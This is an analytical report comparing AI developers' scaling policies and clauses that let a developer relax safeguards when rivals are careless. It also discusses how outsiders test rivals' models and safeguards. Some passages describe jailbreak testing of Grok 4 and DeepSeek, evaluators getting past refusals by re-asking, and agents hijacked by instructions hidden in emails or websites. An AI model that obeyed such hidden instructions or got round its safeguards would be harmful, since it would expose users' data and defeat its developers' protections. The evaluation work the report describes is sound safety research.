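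At higher capabilities, Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for the industry than it commits to itself. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could reliably jailbreak a model or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. That would probably require security at around RAND's level 4. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry standard.

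An appendix on competitors covers three situations, and Anthropic's promise differs in each:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
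- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", as far as it can judge that posture, and will delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt the measure at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

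Anthropic makes no fourth promise about competitors with weaker safeguards. Suppose three competitors are about to build highly capable models, and only two of them protect theirs well. If Anthropic has no clear lead, the first promise does not apply. The second requires evidence that every such competitor has good safeguards, so it does not apply either. Anthropic would still have to provide the protections it promises unconditionally, but the appendix would not require it to wait.

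Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in other circumstances, and the July text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic can therefore still choose whether to wait in the case that the 2024 clause addressed.

The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably relate to automated research. A model could be dangerous in biology long before that, and only the promise about better safeguards would then connect Anthropic's conduct to its rivals'.

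### Proof, disclosure and approval at Anthropic

Under the new structure, Anthropic's second promise binds it only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so a lack of evidence leaves it free. OpenAI, by contrast, has to confirm that a rival is careless before it may relax its safeguards, which on paper means keeping them when evidence is lacking. Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether one of the appendix's situations has arisen, and it plans to use its own judgement in those cases. It hopes that developers will invest in demonstrations of safety that others can check, which would make the promise easier to trigger. But a rival that wanted Anthropic held to a high standard would first have to open its own practices to inspection.

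On disclosure, Anthropic now promises more than Google and in some respects more than OpenAI. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges the absolute risk from the industry's models to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other developers, the report must address four further matters:

1. what Anthropic knows about how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
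2. how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk
3. the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or advancing further
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

OpenAI's clause does not require it to publish the full comparison or explain how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic may redact its report, and might well remove details about a rival's security. It promises to note each redaction and to try to give a brief reason.

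Approval also becomes harder if the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report. In this case, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Among the policies compared here, this is the clearest requirement that somebody other than the executives agree. Its weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how the policy applies and could treat the comparison as a minor consideration.

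Risk Reports require external review only if they cover a highly capable model and contain significant redactions, though the Trust can request a review at any time. A comparison involving a less capable but biologically dangerous model could therefore receive no outside review. Even a reviewer with the unredacted report would see only Anthropic's evidence about a rival, not the rival's own records.

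### Anthropic's reasons and the main objection

In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. One was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results. Another reason was that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but they mostly had not.

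The third reason was that the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have redefined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

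These reasons explain why Anthropic might fail to meet its old standards, but not why it should continue when it does, since the old policy required it to stop. To justify continuing, Anthropic needs its separate argument that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful developers. That argument is about what rivals might do, and Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". The 2024 clause allowed a relaxation if a particular rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew the general commitment in advance because it thought such a situation was likely.

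Critics objected mainly to the loss of an unconditional promise. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. One commenter on the post replied that if the policy depended on what others did, Anthropic could have said so directly. The commenter thought Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional and called the change "massive".

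Anthropic's old policy had included an exception for when rivals were careless since 2024, so an attentive reader had warning. But the policy opened with Anthropic's public commitment to keep risks acceptable, and most people would have remembered that instead. The more serious loss is practical, because the old policy required Anthropic to justify a departure from its rule, while the new one requires it to justify a delay only when its own appendix calls for one.

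Williams and Freund note that even after the change, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Neither OpenAI nor Google has an equivalent unconditional minimum. Anthropic's minimum is suited to today's threats, however, and requires the same protections whether the model helps a novice copy an old weapon or a well-funded team design a new one.

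Late in 2026, Anthropic was more cautious than the appendix required when rivals are careless. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the postponement as proactive and not a response to any incident (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

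At the same time, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends a higher standard than the company promises to meet. The pauses are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without being sure that rivals will do the same. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a careless competitor were about to overtake it, the situation that both the 2024 clause and the 2026 rewrite address.

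The Straits Times also reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This matters for the appendix because a doubling in the rate of progress is part of Anthropic's test for a highly capable model, though METR's measure may differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic specified in July that a large speed-up over a hypothetical world without AI tools does not count if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing. If METR made that kind of comparison, its finding would not by itself trigger the appendix's strongest promises.

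### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a framework in February 2025. Williams and colleagues reviewed the frameworks that October and found no separate clause allowing the companies to relax safeguards because of a rival. The companies instead measure a model's danger by what it adds to the tools people already have, which may include a competitor's model.

Meta's version gives rivals the most influence. The test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular catastrophic attack, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the attack would not happen without "this particular model". In the invented example from earlier, a rival's unprotected model and the company's new one each gave a novice an 8 per cent chance of making a known pathogen. Read literally, Meta's test would keep its model below the critical threshold,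 because the novice could use the rival's, and Meta's strictest obligations would never begin. OpenAI's model would keep its High rating in the same situation, and OpenAI would have to justify weaker protections. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

When Meta decides how to release a model below the critical threshold, it also weighs the model's benefits, which may lead it to apply fewer protections. Williams and colleagues point out that other companies could then treat Meta's release as the baseline for their own models. Those companies could cite a release that Meta justified by its benefits as evidence that their own risk is small.

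Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models", whose weights anyone can download. Open-weights models are a safer comparison than most because Microsoft can test them directly and their developers cannot withdraw copies that people already have. Amazon asks whether a model offers a material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". That wording does not mention competitors' models, but it could cover them.

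### The six policies compared

The table compares these provisions with OpenAI's clause. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are based on the February 2025 wording. A dash means that Williams and colleagues describe no specific rule on that point.

| Developer and date of text | What brings rivals into the decision | Standard of proof | Minimum level | Public notice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
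| OpenAI, April 2025 (section 4.3) | A rival might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | "Rigorously confirm" | Stronger than the rival's | Must acknowledge the adjustment | Chief executive or a designated person, advised by the SAG; the board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar models have weaker misuse protections or security | None | None fixed; matching similar models' security can be enough | None; may inform governments of unmitigated risk | An unnamed "governance function" |
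| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on other developers' risk to justify proceeding | None for weaker rivals; "strong evidence" before careful rivals bind it | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons | Comparison and its role in the published Risk Report, with redactions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the comparison plays a major role |
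| Meta, February 2025 | Another tool already makes the same attack possible | — | — | — | — |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weights models, offer similar help | — | — | — | — |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools offer similar help | — | — | — | — |

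## Establishing that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold

Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's weak safeguards matter only if the rival's system has High or Critical capability. OpenAI therefore has to rate another company's model on OpenAI's own scale.

### Why caution reverses

A developer that overestimates its own model's capabilities adds unnecessary safeguards, but one that overestimates a rival's may remove safeguards its own model needs. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks the threshold, and the evidence puts a model's true score between 40 and 70. A cautious developer would assume 70 for its own model and add protections. For a rival's model, it would assume 40 and keep its existing protections, and would consider relaxing them only if the whole range were above 60.

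OpenAI treats its capability tests as a lower bound, so it has reason to worry when one of its own models scores just below the threshold. Underestimating a rival's model, however, is fairly harmless, because poor testing that makes the model look weaker keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place. The greater risk is overestimating the rival's model, which can happen if a test is easier than a real attack, test answers leaked into the model's training data, or the rival exaggerates its model's abilities.

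Anthropic's 2026 policy has a similar asymmetry. The more highly Anthropic rates its competitors' models, the less likely it is to conclude that it has a clear lead, which would require it to delay.

### How developers judge their own models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its ASL-3 standard before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed weaker protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, and the company could no longer show this for Opus 4. It did rule out that the model needed the next standard up. Anthropic planned to keep testing, and it might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Even with full access to the model, then, Anthropic could not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

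OpenAI needed 25 days to settle a similar question about Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI relied on benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included test material (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than OpenAI's previous model, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system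 from an ordinary account.

One of the two ways to meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI described results for one browser and one operating system, so it had to judge how far the ability would carry over to other systems. Its judgement seems reasonable, but a competitor could not have made it in August, when OpenAI had published no scores and had not released the model. Being unable to rule out that the model met the threshold was a good reason for OpenAI to tighten its own controls, but it would have been a poor reason for other developers to loosen theirs.

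### The rival's own account

A developer knows its model better than outsiders do, so its statement that the model has reached a dangerous level deserves weight. But such statements are often precautionary. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 in 2025, it said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, though an outsider who saw the activation might have concluded that it had. OpenAI likewise writes that it "treated" a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, which is weaker than a finding that the model was High. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level, and Google may raise the alert threshold if the model is still far from that level.

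Declarations that a model has crossed a threshold will also tend to come from the rivals whose conduct gives OpenAI the least reason to use the clause. A company that tests for dangerous abilities and publishes the results probably has a policy that calls for safeguards when it finds them. The careless developer the clause is meant for is less likely to run the tests, and even less likely to publish the results.

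The scores in a system card allow a more detailed comparison, but Williams and colleagues caution that companies' public claims may be incomplete, use different methods or exaggerate performance. For example, a competitor could have cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench as proof of extraordinary ability, although OpenAI itself did not think the score was sufficient evidence. OpenAI also obtained the published Astra results with a special level of access for cybersecurity work, so they don't describe the version ordinary customers use.

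### Thresholds that do not translate

Even when a rival firmly concludes that its model has crossed a danger threshold, it is using its own definition of that threshold. Biology is the clearest example because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have thresholds for it. Anthropic revised its higher one in May 2026 and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of changes to company documents, the old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires that the model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

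| Developer and level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical training | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one if the model runs the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous novel agent, or producing a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
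| Google, tracked level | Groups with low to medium resources | Attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm |
| Google, critical level | Groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Making known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team without world-leading specialists | Developing a novel chemical or biological weapon from start to finish |

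OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons are the closest match. If Anthropic confirmed that a model had reached its threshold, that would be good evidence that OpenAI would rate the model High, but Anthropic could not determine whether Opus 4 had reached it.

The other levels do not correspond closely. A model might greatly help trained biologists in a small, poorly funded group produce a known pathogen but be too technical for beginners. It could reach Google's critical level, because Google specifies the group's resources and not its training. It would not reach OpenAI's High level, which concerns novices, or its Critical level, unless it could also do the work by itself or help create a new threat. Conversely, a model that guides a beginner through making a known chemical weapon with a limited death toll might reach OpenAI's High level but only Google's lower,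 tracked level.

OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, covers a model that can produce a known but regulated pathogen without human help. Such a model might not meet Anthropic's higher threshold, because the weapon isn't new. A model that can help an expert develop a novel agent also reaches Critical, but it might not meet Anthropic's threshold if it can't replace the world's best specialists.

Google has only one critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI could not tell from an announcement that a Google model had reached it whether to treat the model as High or Critical. OpenAI would have to compare the underlying evidence with its own definitions. It would also have to check which version of its policy the rival used for the finding, since a revised threshold can change a model's status without any change in the model.

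### Testing a closed model from outside

OpenAI can avoid some of these problems by buying access to a rival's model and running its own tests. It already sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. Running the same tests on both companies' models would make the scores comparable. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent about $85 on each long simulated attack by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

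Refusals are a greater obstacle because a rival's public model, unlike the versions OpenAI tests in-house, has its refusals and filters in place. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 per cent. A competitor that met refusals this often would learn little about the model's skill. It might also underestimate the model by prompting it badly, giving it poor supporting software or stopping it too early.

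All of these problems make the rival's model look weaker than it is. Completing a dangerous task in a test is therefore much more informative than failing one, since a failure could mean that the model lacked the ability, refused or needed better tools. But the completed task still has to resemble the harm in the threshold. A company can simulate a network attack fairly realistically on its own computers. In biology, it may have only written questions, which a model can answer correctly without being close to the threshold. OpenAI therefore allows for slower "deep dives" on its own models, including laboratory studies and expert testing, when automated scores are inconclusive. It could try the same with a rival's public model, but refusals would again limit what participants could get from it.

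Government evaluators sometimes receive versions of a closed model with fewer restrictions, so they can measure its ability better. A competitor can use the results if the evaluators publish them.

### Models with downloadable weights

Refusals are a much smaller problem with an open-weight model, because a tester can run it privately, modify it and often remove its trained refusals. Outsiders can therefore measure its abilities directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against closed models that companies had released earlier.

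AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. It classed 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 8 as suitable for experts with more than ten years' experience, and the rest as in between. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but AISI got past this by asking again.

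AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

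AISI stated several limits of its evaluation. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gave less weight to results from the simulated networks because it had fewer of them, and they lacked active defenders. When a model stalled partway through an attack, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The results also cover only cybersecurity, so a company could not use them to claim that GLM-5.2 was dangerous in biology.

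A further limit for OpenAI is that AISI measured the gap between models, not whether either had crossed a company's threshold. OpenAI could infer that GLM-5.2 might be High because it performed comparably on the short tasks to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in February. But that inference needs evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex really was High, which the rating doesn't provide if OpenAI assigned it as a precaution.

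### Applying OpenAI's threshold to Kimi K3

The difficulty is clearer with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The score also counts intermediate steps in an attack. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

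In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. They tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

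OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The published results seem to fall short of this standard because the simulated network was not hardened and ExploitBench gives the model a flaw to exploit, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. However, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, and GLM-5.2 had roughly matched a model that OpenAI treated as High, which suggests that Kimi K3 could also be rated High.

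A company that wanted to use the clause could emphasise the comparison and ignore the threshold's definition. Because overestimating a rival's model is the dangerous error, OpenAI should require evidence that the model meets the definition, and more of it than this preliminary assessment by AISI and CAISI contains. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall ability from a single benchmark.

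### Models that outsiders cannot test

A developer cannot run any of these tests on a competitor's unreleased system, which the clause also covers. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI itself was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, so competitors could not buy access to the model or download it. Selected outside assessors were working inside OpenAI by then, but their job was to examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not to rate its models for competitors.

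If a rival's model is unreleased, a developer would have to rely on the rival's statements, press reports or a forecast from earlier models. Forecasts are risky because progress is uneven. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023, and it warned that its July results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A developer that assumed another such jump could wrongly conclude that a rival had built a dangerous model, so OpenAI could hardly treat such a forecast as rigorous confirmation.

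Thresholds for AI self-improvement are hard to apply to a rival's model, even with access to it. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving "every OpenAI researcher" a very capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. One measure of Critical is whether, for several months, a model makes it possible to achieve a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google's highest level likewise refers to its own researchers. To apply such a threshold to a rival, OpenAI would need to know how much the model speeds up the rival's own research. The best evidence for that is in the rival's internal records, and an outsider's capability test can provide only an indirect estimate.

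## What can be learned from outside about a rival's safeguards

OpenAI's trigger requires both that a rival's model be dangerous and that the rival lack safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. Outsiders have less evidence about the safeguards than about the danger. Anyone with an account can see how a model answers, but some protections act only after the answer, only on certain customers or only inside the company.

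The dangerous error is to underrate the rival's safeguards, and Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect it. Developers take some measures before release that may not be apparent from a model's behaviour. Different techniques can achieve the same result, so a rival without OpenAI's kind of filter may be just as well protected. Companies also seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards, which leaves OpenAI without a firm standard for judging the rival's.

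### What a customer can see

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to observe. A tester sends the model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it answers. The count describes one version of the model in one product on one date, and the developer can change the model's instructions at any time.

Filters are harder to observe because a blocked request can look like a refusal by the model. They may also block only the few steps that make a biological weapon feasible. A tester who would rather not collect those details may ask only about related material, get full answers and wrongly conclude that no filter exists.

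Account monitoring works over days or weeks. If a tester's account stays open, the rival may have missed the testing, or noticed it and decided that the account was harmless. Vetted access can also mislead testers. If a rival approves a well-known AI company for its less restricted service, that company's staff will get answers that a stranger would not.

| Safeguard | What an outsider can see | Best public evidence | Likely error |
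|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Whether the model answers a given request | Independent tests that state the model version, product and date | Treating weak refusals as proof that no other protection exists |
| Input and output filters | Some blocked requests, often with no sign of what blocked them | The developer's description of its filters, together with outside tests | Missing a narrow filter because the test requests fell outside it |
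| Account monitoring and bans | What happens to the tester's own account | The developer's reports of accounts it has closed | Taking a few quiet days as a sign that nobody is watching |
| Vetted access | The application process and published conditions | A comparison of what vetted and ordinary customers get | Judging the public's access from a vetted account |
| Weight security | Almost nothing, unless the weights are public | Disclosed breaches, and claims that name the attackers they cover | Taking secrecy for weakness |
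| Monitoring of models in training or internal use | Nothing directly | Incident reports | Taking one gap as a sign that the developer monitors nothing |

A rival's terms of service can also limit testing. AI developers generally forbid customers to bypass safety measures, and several forbid them to use the service to build competing models. Such terms might allow a competitor to count refusals to plain requests, but jailbreak testing involves trying to bypass safety measures, so the competitor would normally need permission or risk losing its account. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from governments and independent researchers, who choose their own questions and may not test what OpenAI needs to know.

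### How much a successful test proves

Suppose OpenAI initially puts the chance that a rival lacks comparable safeguards at 30 per cent. A tester then sends harmful requests to the rival's model and gets useful answers. Suppose this would happen 95 per cent of the time if the rival lacks such safeguards, and 30 per cent of the time if it is well protected but relies on layers the tester can't see, such as account monitoring that would stop a real attacker early. All of these numbers are invented.

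Out of 1,000 rivals like this one, 300 would lack comparable safeguards, and the test would succeed against 285 of them. It would also succeed against 210 of the 700 that have comparable safeguards. The test would therefore succeed against 495 rivals, of which 285, or about 58 per cent, lack comparable safeguards. Most people who had just watched a model answer dangerous questions would probably put the chance much higher.

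If OpenAI took "rigorously confirm" to mean 95 per cent certainty, the odds that the rival's safeguards are missing would have to rise from 3:7 (30 per cent) to 19:1. That requires evidence about 44 times as likely when the safeguards are missing as when they are present (19 ÷ (3/7) ≈ 44). A successful test is only about 3 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.30). For a single test to provide 95 per cent certainty, it would have to succeed against no more than about 2 per cent of well-protected rivals.

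Repeating the test may not help, because the results aren't independent. If they were, four successes would be enough, since 3.2 to the fourth power is about 100. But if a rival tolerates weak refusals because it relies on account monitoring, its model will give the same answers next week, and the tester still won't be able to see the monitoring. If every repeat comes out the same way for this reason, the chance stays at 58 per cent however many times the tester tries.

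After one success, OpenAI would still need evidence from a different source that is about 14 times more likely if the safeguards were missing than if they were in place. For example, the rival might admit that it does not monitor accounts, or investigators might find that criminals had used the model openly for months.

The test is more informative when the model refuses. The chance that the rival lacks comparable safeguards then falls from 30 to about 3 per cent, because models from only 15 of the 300 unprotected rivals would refuse, compared with 490 of the 700 protected ones. Black-box testing is therefore much better at showing that OpenAI should keep its safeguards than at showing that it may relax them.

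The result also depends on the starting figure. If OpenAI started with a 70 per cent suspicion, one successful test would raise it to 88 per cent. If a company wants to relax its safeguards, much of its justification can come from its initial low opinion of its rival.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and researchers at two competitors objected within days. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*). He added that even DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needed a jailbreak. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results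 (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

The most direct evidence came from an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), based on tests from 10 and 11 July. By 15 July the poster had noticed new keyword-based filters, which blocked some queries, apparently about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm, but did not stop any of the methods in the post. By 16 July the poster had spoken to a member of xAI's safety staff and had seen no further changes.

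On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which describes a policy of refusing requests that show clear intent to cause serious harm. xAI put this policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Separate filters covered biological and chemical weapons in all its products. For cyberattacks, xAI judged that refusals were enough because the model was still weaker than human professionals.

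xAI reported that Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests in its standard test and at most 1 per cent when testers added jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a public test in which a model carries out harmful tasks with software tools, the figure was 14 per cent.

These results don't show that the July critics were wrong. xAI wrote the requests for the refusal test, used another AI model to grade the answers and ran the test with the refusal policy in place. It does not say in the card when it added each safeguard. The low figures may reflect protections that xAI improved after the launch, or jailbreaks weaker than the ones outsiders used. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, called xAI's claims dubious because the model still answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, but acknowledged that xAI might have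 chosen narrow safeguards that worked where they applied.

The critics were right that xAI had published nothing, and the outside tests are good evidence that Grok 4's protections were weak at launch. But a competitor that concluded on 11 July that Grok 4 had no filters would have had to revise that view within four days. By late August, it would have needed new tests to show that the documented filters didn't work. A company invoking the clause would also have had to discount its own researchers' opinions somewhat, because they work for a competitor of xAI. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment for the same reason.

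xAI has since published more. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the company explains that it trains its filters on real user requests as well as artificial ones, and uses Grok itself to generate attacks. It also reused its earlier refusal test, so any weaknesses in that test carried over. The SpaceXAI *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, has sections on cyber, biological and chemical safeguards.

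### DeepSeek and downloadable weights

Outsiders can learn more about a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they were less secure than American models and performed worse. With a jailbreak, the DeepSeek models responded to 94 per cent of malicious requests and the American models to 8 per cent, according to GovCon Exec. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models, on requests that included phishing and malware.

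CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own computers, so the results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's online service, where the company may screen requests or close accounts. The comparison also included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights can't be downloaded. If CAISI tested them through the companies' ordinary services, part of the gap may reflect protections around the American models rather than differences in how the companies trained them.

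For judging misuse, though, the downloaded weights are the right thing to test, because an attacker can download them too. Anyone who runs the model privately avoids the developer's filters and account monitoring, as they would with stolen weights. The model's tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but further training can remove it.

For this reason, OpenAI could confirm missing safeguards more easily for an open-weight model than for any other. The hidden safeguards that weakened the test in the calculation above don't exist once a model runs on someone else's machine. Weight security is also absent, since anyone can download the weights. The one protection that could remain is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But if that worked, the model would lack the dangerous capability, and OpenAI's case would fail at the capability step.

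The politics of CAISI's evaluation are a reason for some caution, since its report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests, so bias is easier to check for than it would be with a closed model. AISI also later got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is consistent with CAISI's findings.

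Not all of CAISI's security findings are relevant to the clause. GovCon Exec also reports that DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to be hijacked when working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A later NIST post repeats that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable and explains that hijackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails or websites. The usual victim is the agent's own user, who may lose private data. This is a real weakness, but OpenAI can learn little from it about whether a terrorist could get help with a weapon.

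### Published policies and running safeguards

A company may promise a safeguard in its policy without switching it on for a particular model, and a safeguard that is switched on may not work. For example, xAI's framework of December 2025 describes training models to refuse clearly criminal requests as its "most basic safeguard" and provides for heightened safeguards in some cases (xAI, 2025). Readers can learn from it what xAI intends, but they would need tests to find out how often the safeguards succeed.

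The forum post on load-bearing safeguards compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had published about their protections against biological misuse. Its author thought Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their filters were robust, but could not tell whether some companies kept their safeguards on all the time. According to the author, Google DeepMind also used filters but did not mention in its report that they blocked harmful answers. A competitor relying on the report alone could have counted this safeguard as missing.

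The companies' claims about weight security were harder still to compare:

- Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, but its standard left out insiders with access to systems that process the weights. The author thought this exclusion covered many people.
- OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, without naming the attackers it had in mind.
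- Google DeepMind claimed to have reached level 2 on RAND's scale. It gave no supporting evidence, but the author found the claim entirely credible.
- xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated attacker who was not backed by a state. The author found this very implausible, and xAI had not justified it either.

The author believed one unsupported claim and rejected another. That may well be right, since Google's claim was more modest and the company has long experience with security. But the judgement rests on general knowledge of the two companies, not on evidence about how either stores its weights. OpenAI could form the same opinion of xAI and still be far from rigorously confirming it.

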